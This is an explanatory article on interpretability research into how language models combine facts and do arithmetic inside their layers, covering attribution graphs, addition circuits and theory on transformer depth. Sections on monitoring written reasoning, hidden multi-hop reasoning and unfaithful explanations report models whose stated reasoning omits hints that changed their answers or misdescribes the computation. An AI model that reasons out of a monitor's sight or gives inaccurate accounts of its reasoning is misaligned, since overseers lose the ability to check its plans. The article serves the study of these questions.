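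This may also explain a failed experiment by Balesni and colleagues. They trained first-hop facts into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and second-hop facts into later ones, so that they would be in the right order, but the model still couldn't combine them. Order alone was unlikely to explain the failure, because facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the state a model produces when it recalls "Hay" differs from the state it needs to look up a fact about Hay.

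Zhang and colleagues overcame the mismatch by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the state passed through the same layers twice. This looped model scored 97 percent when only the second fact was unpractised and 84 percent when both were. On facts in ordinary language, it scored 79 and 66 percent. The looped model also represented the recalled bridge entity much as it represented an input word. The similarity between the entity's layer 5 state when recalled and its layer 1 state when given as input was 0.81, compared with about 0 in the standard model.

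GPT-6 Astra is also a looped transformer, which could help explain its long chains. After the model finds a bridge entity, a second pass would give it another chance to use facts stored in early layers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence rather than to looping.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Companies and safety researchers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of harmful plans. If models couldn't combine even two facts without writing, any complicated plan would probably have to appear in the text. The results with new and natural facts suggest that models aren't this limited, and newer models can make several hops at once. Models can also make hidden hops while reasoning in writing. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model making two hops per written step could, in principle, reason twice as deeply in the same number of steps.

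Trivia questions that require combining several facts are an imperfect test of this risk because, as Balesni and colleagues note, the facts a model would need to cheat on a test, for example, may already be in its prompt. They recommend testing monitors directly, by having models attempt harmful tasks while another model reads their reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and tool use, without letting them reason in writing first. It estimated how long people need for tasks that each model completes 50% of the time. This time had doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Early estimates for GPT-6 Astra were around 30 minutes, an increase that would have taken more than three years at the earlier rate.

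These times don't translate directly into numbers of hidden steps. A task that takes a person half an hour may be mostly work that a model can do in parallel, while a short chain of facts has to be worked through in order. Astra still often fails on chains that a person who knew the facts could probably complete in under two minutes.

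## Tracing one answer from Dallas to Texas to Austin

Most experiments on two-hop questions look for the bridge entity or replace it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to map the whole route from question to answer. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person might explain this answer in two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. This is probably the best-known chain of reasoning tested inside a commercial model.

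### How to build an attribution graph

The team drew the route as an attribution graph, a diagram that shows, for one prompt, which internal features contributed to which others and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

A model's neurons are hard to use for this because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the team trained a cross-layer transcoder as a more readable replacement for Haiku's feed-forward parts. The transcoder has 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. Training penalises feature activity, so only about 235 features are active at a typical token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

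Building a graph for a prompt takes four steps:

1. The researchers run Haiku on the prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. These patterns determine which earlier tokens each attention head reads from. They also fix the rescaling before each layer, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from Haiku's.
2. They calculate the direct effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the output.
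3. They prune the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
4. They group features with related roles by hand and label each group.

With attention and rescaling fixed, the effects in the second step are linear:

effect of s on t = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is how active feature s is, and w_st is the strength of its connection to feature t on this prompt. The effects on a feature add up to its total input, and the feature activates only if that total passes a threshold.

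The connections in the graph show how much each feature contributes on one prompt, but they don't show the effect of removing a feature. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 4. A Texas feature contributes 2 and a feature for capitals contributes 3, so the total is 5 and the Austin feature activates. The graph would show connections of 2 and 3. Without the Texas feature, the total would be 3 and the Austin feature would not activate at all.

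The error terms correct every difference between the replacement and Haiku, so the adjusted replacement always gives exactly Haiku's output on the prompt. Matching outputs are therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

### Two routes to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the features that promote naming a capital together activate features that promote "Austin". So even the two-step route has two branches that run in parallel until they meet.

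Lindsey and colleagues also found direct positive connections from the Dallas features to "Austin", which bypass Texas. They conclude that the model performs two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. Almost every prompt they investigated involved several routes at once. They also found a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely specifically when it is the probable next word. They suspect that this feature regulates the model's confidence, much like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found.

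To check the graph against Haiku itself, the team inhibited one group of features at a time by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital. Haiku then answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals.

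Some of this agreement is almost automatic, because attention stays fixed during these experiments, so inhibiting one feature nearly always has the predicted effect on the features directly connected to it. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is whether the later effects follow. We therefore learn little from the weaker Texas features and more from the change from Austin to other state capitals. The team also usually tried the intervention over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

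### Four tests of the Texas step

A reasoning trail first needs an internal state that carries the intermediate result, and the Texas features appear to do this. The team labelled these features by looking at the texts that activate them, so the labels could be wrong. One feature, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas. But the team chose the labels before running the interventions, so it couldn't have fitted them to the results.

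Sequential computation also requires the Texas features to come before whatever the model builds on them. They do on this route, because they feed the features that promote "Austin". However, every connection in an attribution graph runs forward through the model, so any chain in the graph would meet this requirement. The shortcut could also have made "Austin" somewhat more likely before the Texas features had any effect.

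The third test, which provides the strongest evidence, is whether changing the intermediate result changes the answer accordingly. The team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". General damage might have stopped it from answering "Austin", but would probably not have made it name the capital of the inserted state. Other replacements also worked, though some that weren't US states had to be applied more strongly.

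The last test is whether the Texas route carries most of the effect, and a successful swap doesn't establish that. Suppose the Texas route adds 3 points to the score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 5. If the swap sets the Texas features to zero and adds equally strong California features, Austin keeps 5 points and Sacramento gets 3, so the answer stays the same. If the swap instead sets the Texas features to the negative of their normal value, the Texas route subtracts 3 points, which leaves Austin with 2 and Sacramento with 3. The answer then changes to Sacramento, even though the shortcut supplied more than 60 percent of Austin's original score.

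Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic report that they often needed such settings to change a prediction, pushing features to negative values and activating inserted features well above their usual level. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. Passing the fourth test would require measuring how much each route contributes at normal strengths.

### What the graph leaves out

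Without the error terms, the replacement is much less accurate. In an 18-layer research model, it predicted the same next token as the original on about 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The 50 percent figure does not apply to Haiku, for which Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the research model.

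Inaccuracies also build up along a chain. When the team changed a feature in both the research model and its replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the effects increasingly diverged over more layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single connection than for a long series of them.

Error terms can also stop the tracing, because they affect later features but have no traceable causes. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. The graph contained almost nothing but error terms for the scrambled words, so the team couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request.

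Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they warn that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas case shows that Haiku can use an intermediate result, but not how often models work this way. If short chains are easier to trace than complex computations, the published cases will overrepresent them.

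### Does simplification create the short chain?

Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the connections in a typical graph. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. On one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default level of pruning), and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

Pruning alone would not make a diffuse computation look like a chain. It keeps enough nodes to account for about 80 percent of the estimated influence on the output. Suppose one chain carried 40 percent of the influence and 600 minor features carried 0.1 percent each. Pruning would have to keep 400 of the minor features to reach 80 percent, so the graph would still look crowded.

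The greater risk comes later, when researchers reduce hundreds of nodes to a diagram with a few labelled boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect that a problem is maths. That choice is reasonable for an illustration, but it means nobody knows how much of Haiku's answer depends on the parts shown in the Dallas diagram.

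The cross-layer transcoder itself also shortens chains. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output had a length of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. The separate transcoders produced a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer.

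Seven layers that each strengthen the same concept look much more like refinement than composition, but the cross-layer graph shows them as one step. Because the graph mainly shows changes from one concept to another, such as from Dallas to Texas, it tends to make a model look more like a series of distinct stages than it is. The swap to Sacramento still shows that Texas matters, but the two steps in the diagram could involve many layers of gradual work.

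### Explaining where the model looks

The first graphs also left out why attention heads read from particular tokens. In the Dallas prompt, attention has to bring information about the city to the end of the sentence. The graph includes that information, but not why the heads read it.

For some prompts this was the most important part. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph only connected the first "Sally" to the answer, without showing how the model found the right name. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to show this step.

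An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and a higher score makes it more likely to read from that token. Leaving out small correction terms, the extension divides the score into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ a_i × b_j × m_ij

Here a_i is the activity of a feature at the token doing the reading, b_j is the activity of a feature at the token it might read from, and m_ij is how strongly the head responds to that pair. In the Sally example, the relevant heads responded both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. When the team suppressed the features marking "Sally" as an aunt's name, the model predicted other typical names for aunts.

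Even a single attention step can combine several parallel processes. For a sentence about Aunt Mary Sue, some attention heads matched "Mary" with the word that had followed "Mary" earlier. The same heads also matched features for aunts' names at both positions. Each match helps the model find "Sue" without depending on the other.

The extension explains why a token got a high score, but doesn't automatically identify why other tokens scored lower. It also uses a different kind of feature, which makes effects through the feed-forward parts non-linear and possibly specific to one prompt. To change the model's behaviour, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3 to 10 percent of the attention heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, which suggests that some heads compensate for others, as in the Hydra effect.

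### The same prompt in other models

Researchers have found a Texas step in several open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations report that Gemma 2 2B activates Texas features and then features that promote "Austin". This much weaker model also has shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The group calls attribution graphs "execution traces" because each covers a single prompt and can't directly show how a model stores facts in general.

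In a demonstration on Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, suppressing the "capital" step made a model answer "Texas" instead of "Austin". This is the expected result if the model composes two steps and loses the second but keeps the result of the first. The research group OpenMOSS has also rebuilt the Dallas graph on Neuronpedia using Qwen3-1.7B, with readable replacements for both the attention and feed-forward parts.

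These graphs all rely on trained replacements, so they could share the same distortions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. On similar questions about cities, states and capitals, it found small sets of neurons that link a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer. The Texas step is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder, although all these tests use almost the same kind of question.

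### Could another circuit explain the same answer?

In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a two-hop riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", the bridge entity. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons in a smaller model and tested all 4,096 subsets.

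The first experiment used simple questions about capitals. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and this signal showed no sign of containing information about a particular country. Comparing the 12 neurons with random ones would not have been enough to show this.

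For two-hop questions, Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from a question about the first hop alone, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. The table shows how often this made the model prefer the bridge entity to the right answer.

| Model | Answers changed by all 12 neurons | Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question | Changed answers where non-overlapping subsets each sufficed |
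| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

In many cases, then, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer. The true number may be higher, because Yavuz searched only among the 12 selected neurons. Alternative groups were more common when the model was less confident in its answer, probably because a smaller change was then enough to alter it.

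Part of the effect was damage, since copying values from an unrelated two-hop question typically removed 85 to 92 percent of the preference for the right answer. These small models also often answer two-hop questions with the bridge entity without any intervention, so "Simba" may just be the answer they give when the second hop fails. The Sacramento result is harder to explain this way, because the model had to complete the second hop with a different U.S. state to produce that answer.

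There is also a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. Suppose five components add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points to an answer that needs 5 points to be chosen. The component that adds 5 is enough alone, and so are the pairs that add 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. With thousands of components, there are many more such combinations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well. In the intact model all the components run together, so a circuit that can produce the answer alone need not be the one that contributes most to it.

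The circuit researchers find also depends on choices they make during the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices about how to find and test a circuit, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

These results don't all weaken the Texas explanation equally. If two separate groups of neurons both represent Texas, more than one list of neurons can explain the answer, but "first Texas, then Austin" can still be true. If one group represents Texas and another links Dallas directly to Austin, as in the Dallas shortcut, the same answer has two different explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence for both cases, including several routes in Llama 2 7B that write the answer at the same time.

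### A change of priorities at Anthropic

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts work together. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text are progressing better, and Anthropic already uses them for monitoring, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

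The change came partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version of the Jacobian lens finds the intermediate results of this unwritten reasoning more reliably than the original. If a monitor detects a harmful intermediate conclusion, that may justify a closer look, even if nobody can tell how much the final answer depends on it.

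## Adding two numbers by parallel routes

In the Dallas example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used a route through Texas alongside a direct shortcut, and either could favour the right answer. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "36+59=", they found two routes that work out different parts of the answer, so the model needs both.

One route estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which in turn activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, like an entry in a memorised addition table. This feature then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

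Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. The estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction and still identify the right number. In the schoolbook method, you can't work out the tens digit until you have added the ones and know whether to carry. Neither of Haiku's two routes depends on the other's result, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes any carried ten.

Each route still has steps that happen in order, and Lindsey and colleagues tested one of these steps in an unexpected setting, academic citations. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so its volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and Haiku uses the feature for 6 and 9 to predict that year. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9 = 18.

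### Haiku's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation. It answered 95. When they asked how, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this version of the question contained the same features as before. The arithmetic in the explanation is correct, and the model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the graph shows no carry, and the explanation leaves out the size estimate.

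Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever weight changes improve its predictions.

Attribution graphs are incomplete, so Haiku may represent a carry that the graph doesn't show. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes on another model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and found that sums, carries and individual digits became readable in a consistent order through the layers. That looks like a stepwise method, but the model may not use the readable carries to produce its answer.

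In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested whether Olmo 3 7B uses carries when it works through additions in writing. Probes could read the carries from the model's internal state. Dalton then tried to switch a carry between 0 and 1 in problems where the switch should change exactly one digit of the answer. One patching method produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases in an early version of the model and 8 of 64 in the final version. A second method never did. The model could still use carries, since Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

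### Numbers as positions on circles

Haiku's graph shows which features take part in the addition, but not how a layer adds two numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues at Goodfire and several universities, examined this in Llama 3.1 8B and found a small addition module in the feed-forward part of layer 18. The module represents each number as a position on several circles at once.

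Each circle has a period T, the number of steps that make a full turn. The number n sits at the angle

angle = 360° × n / T

On the circle with period 10, the number 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Adding the angles gives 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. Numbers that differ by a multiple of the period share a position, so a position on each circle gives only the remainder after dividing by that circle's period.

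Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8 for periods 2, 5 and 10. The table also includes period 100, which the module uses too, and the angle between neighbouring numbers.

| Period | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum | Angle between neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180° |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 72° |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 36° |
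| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 3.6° |

The model calculates all these remainders at the same time. The first three, 0, 4 and 4, are the same for 4, 14, 24 and every other number ending in 4. The circle with period 100 separates these numbers, but it places 14 only 3.6° from 13 and 15, so a little noise could make the model mistake one for another. On the circle with period 2, 14 is directly opposite both neighbours. The circles with long periods therefore give the approximate sum and those with short periods make it exact, much like the two routes in Haiku.

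Feucht and colleagues tested the smallest circle by switching off the two neurons that write to it. The model then gave more probability to numbers next to the right answer, as one would expect if it had computed the approximate sum but had less information about whether the exact sum was odd or even.

They identified 28 neurons in the module, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in the layer's feed-forward part. The 28 fall into separate groups, one for each period. Switching them all off reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 95 to 24 percent. When the researchers switched off all the neurons in that feed-forward part except these 28, accuracy fell only to 86 percent.

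### Six months after August

Llama uses the same module for questions about the calendar. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Llama represents months on a circle of twelve at the word "August", but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find such a circle for the answer at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. This suggests that Llama does not compute the answer by moving six places around the circle.

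They used activation patching to test the order of the steps, copying only the few directions in the model's state that carry a particular item. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. These swaps almost always worked just before the addition in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower because the model had already combined the month with the number.

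Feucht and colleagues then copied results between ordinary sums and calendar questions. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February, whatever the original question was. Across such tests, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it answers month questions correctly without intervention. In the other direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14 or sometimes 114. Across many such pairs, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time. The extra 100 makes sense if the model relies on these circles, because all their periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

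The swaps also show that the model adds first and converts the total to a month afterwards. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but copying the model's internal result for each into an ordinary sum produced different numbers, so the model had not yet converted them. Some of its mistakes come from the conversion. When the model gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October", copying its internal result into an ordinary sum still produced the right total (here 30) in 63 percent of attempts.

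Llama is therefore well described as first converting August to 8, then adding 6, and then converting 14 to February. The steps occur in order, and replacing the intermediate sum changes the answer accordingly. But the middle step consists of several smaller additions that run in parallel, one for each circle, so the calculation is both sequential and parallel.

The evidence that the circles themselves carry the sum is weaker. Feucht and colleagues could change the answer by moving the model's state to new positions on the circles, but only after making the circles ten times their natural size. The swaps worked without any enlargement, so they probably transferred something that the circles leave out. Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Feucht and colleagues also did not study how the model converts 14 to February, and they tested only this model.

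### Helices in other models

Earlier work found similar circles in other models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers on a helix when adding numbers from 0 to 99. The helix combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line that tracks the number's size.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they ran a patching test in which they replaced the state at one of the two numbers with the nearest state on a fitted helix. The fitted state restored the right answer's score 86 percent as much as the real state did, compared with 37 percent for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it is probably not the only way the models represent numbers.

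GPT-J adds in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward parts in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not identify exactly how the middle stage combines the numbers. They suspect that it uses a rule from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos(a) × cos(b) − sin(a) × sin(b)

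The trigonometric rule requires multiplication, and each of Llama's feed-forward neurons multiplies two separate readings of the state. For calendar questions, Feucht and colleagues found that about 17 of the 28 addition neurons use one reading for the starting time or month and the other for the number to add. This fits the rule but doesn't prove that the model follows it.

Different models may also learn to add in different ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic representations of numbers appear across language models, but that models trained from scratch on addition can learn several strategies, depending on training details such as the optimizer.

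### An algorithm or many rules of thumb?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied much the same models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models) and described the models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". In their account, each important neuron activates under a simple condition, such as when the first number is even or when the result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score for 158, and no neuron calculates the answer alone.

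Nikankin and colleagues found a set of components that accounted for 96 percent of Llama 3 8B's performance on the four basic arithmetic operations. For each operation, they then examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule covers, and 91 percent of the neurons matched at least one rule. They wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, so the 91 percent partly reflects how flexible the list is.

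The lesion results are stronger. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems that rule covers from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems the rule covers because other rules also supported the right answer.

The two accounts overlap. Neurons that activate for sums ending in 4 follow a rule of thumb in one account and help mark a position on a circle in the other. Neurons that activate for results between 150 and 180 play much the same role as the size estimate in Haiku. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter but consider them only part of a larger mechanism.

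The two accounts differ over whether the rules form a system. Neurons on a circle work together and give the right remainder for any pair of numbers, as an algorithm should, while a collection of separate rules could have gaps. Llama can reuse its addition module for months and hours, which is evidence for a system, at least for small sums. Separate rules may better describe subtraction, multiplication and division, since about 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation are not important for the others.

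In both accounts, many neurons contribute to the result at the same time, and the network doesn't use the schoolbook method. The neurons mostly supply different information about the answer instead of repeating the same estimate, so this isn't ensemble averaging.

### Explanations given after an answer

Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, so it could not have helped to produce it. Such an explanation can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. If a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and gives age as the reason, for example, its diagnosis might change for a younger patient. They measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

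gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the gain is 6 of the 20 possible points, or 30 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observer models predicted wrongly. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so their results cover both kinds.

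An explanation can pass this test and still describe the wrong computation. Someone who believed Haiku carries the 1 would correctly predict its answers to most sums, because the schoolbook method and Haiku's two routes usually give the same result. The test shows whether an explanation identifies what the answer depends on, but not whether the model took the steps the explanation lists.

Mayne and colleagues also found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, and suggest that models have some special access to their own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions other evidence for such access. In one earlier experiment, models had to predict labels based on their own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only two names from each prompt did at least as well as the models.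 In one comparison, the classifier was right 57 percent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 percent. The models could therefore have succeeded without inspecting their internal states.

### Working written before an answer

When a model writes out its working before answering, later steps can use what it wrote. A written carry can therefore affect the answer even if the model would not use a carry when answering immediately. The next section covers theorems on how much written working adds.

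In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this by changing numbers in the written working of a small Qwen model they had trained on long multiplication. One problem was 8,493 times 7, which equals 59,451. When they changed a written carry from 2 to 4, the model continued with 59,471. The carry is added to the tens column, so increasing it by 2 should raise the result by 20, as it did.

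Some written steps did not affect the answer. When the model multiplied 7,967 by 1,000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next written digit but not the result of the multiplication. The model had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1, although it still wrote out the full calculation. Such shortcuts were the most common reason that changing a step did not change the answer.

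Dalton took models from three stages of Olmo's training and gave each one the written working from all three. Every model answered more accurately with the final model's working, so the quality of the text mattered more than which model read it. Finished working may already contain the answer, so this result alone doesn't show that the models followed the steps. But hiding the final model's statements about carries from it changed its later predictions more than hiding random parts of the text did, which suggests that it used those statements.

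### What written working leaves out

Models sometimes keep writing after they could already give the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at different points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes to read the eventual answer from the models' internal states. On MMLU, both methods often gave the final answer near the start, long before another model could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, early answers were close to chance and improved as the reasoning progressed.

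Stopping when the probe became confident shortened the text by up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the reasoning on easy questions was therefore unnecessary to reach the answer, even if it was correct. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single written step, and that stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy.

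Written reasoning can also omit something that changed the answer. A common test adds a hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, to a multiple-choice question and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model switches to the hinted option. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

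A keyword search found that the models mentioned hints about 87.5 percent of the time in their reasoning and 28.6 percent of the time in the answers they showed to users. In a related analysis of 10,506 cases where models followed a misleading hint, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that 11.8 percent mentioned it in neither place. Someone reading those responses would see steps leading to the answer, but no sign of the hint that had changed it.

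## Tasks that seem to require many steps in order

A model that answers immediately must fit the whole computation into one pass through its layers. Theorems about idealised transformers set limits on what fits and show that a task can look more sequential than it is. In experiments on small models, researchers can check what a trained network does on a task whose steps they know exactly.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

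Suppose a prompt describes 1,000 swaps among five cups and asks where each cup ends up. A model that worked through one swap per layer would need 1,000 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B has only 80.

Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* describes how the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this intuition. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, if it has to answer immediately, can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, even if the circuits grow wider for longer inputs. Under standard conjectures, TC0 excludes both the cup problem and the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

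The theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, so a particular model may still solve every case up to some length. Daniel Hsu, a machine learning researcher quoted by Quanta, points out that a model could also handle special cases of a problem it can't solve in general.

Written steps lift the limit because the model feeds each written word back into its first layer, but a few steps add little. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that if the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the model still can't solve anything outside TC0. This is because a wide enough network could check every possible written text at once. For an input of 1,024 tokens, for example, the base-2 logarithm is 10, and ten yes-or-no words can form only 1,024 different texts. In general, written steps begin to help substantially only when their number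 grows in proportion to the input's length.

### Eight links in three rounds

A task may need far fewer consecutive steps than the obvious method takes. Suppose each item in a chain from A to I points to the next one, the last item points to itself, and the task is to find the item eight links after A. Following the pointers one at a time takes eight steps. In pointer doubling, every item updates its pointer in every round by copying the pointer of the item it points to:

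new pointer of x = pointer of (pointer of x)

| | A points to | C points to | E points to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | B | D | F |
| After round 1 | C | E | G |
| After round 2 | E | G | I |
| After round 3 | I | I | I |

Three rounds are enough for 8 links, four for 16 and ten for 1,000. The method is fast because all the items update at the same time. They all have to update because nothing indicates in advance which pointers A will need.

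A's pointer is updated to C, then E, then I, and never contains D, F, G or H. All eight links still affect the answer, so damaging any one of them would wrongly seem to support a trail that runs from A to B to C to D and so on.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that transformers can use this trick. In their task, one hop goes from a letter to its previous occurrence in a string, and then to the letter just after that. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to the "b" after the previous "a", and that "b" leads to the "c" after the "b" before it, so two hops give "c". For k hops, a transformer can manage with

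layers = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. Eight hops take 5 layers, and 1,000 hops take 11. Sanford and colleagues also proved that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the logarithm of k unless the model is very wide. This second proof assumes a well-known conjecture about how quickly parallel computers can tell one large ring from two rings of half the size.

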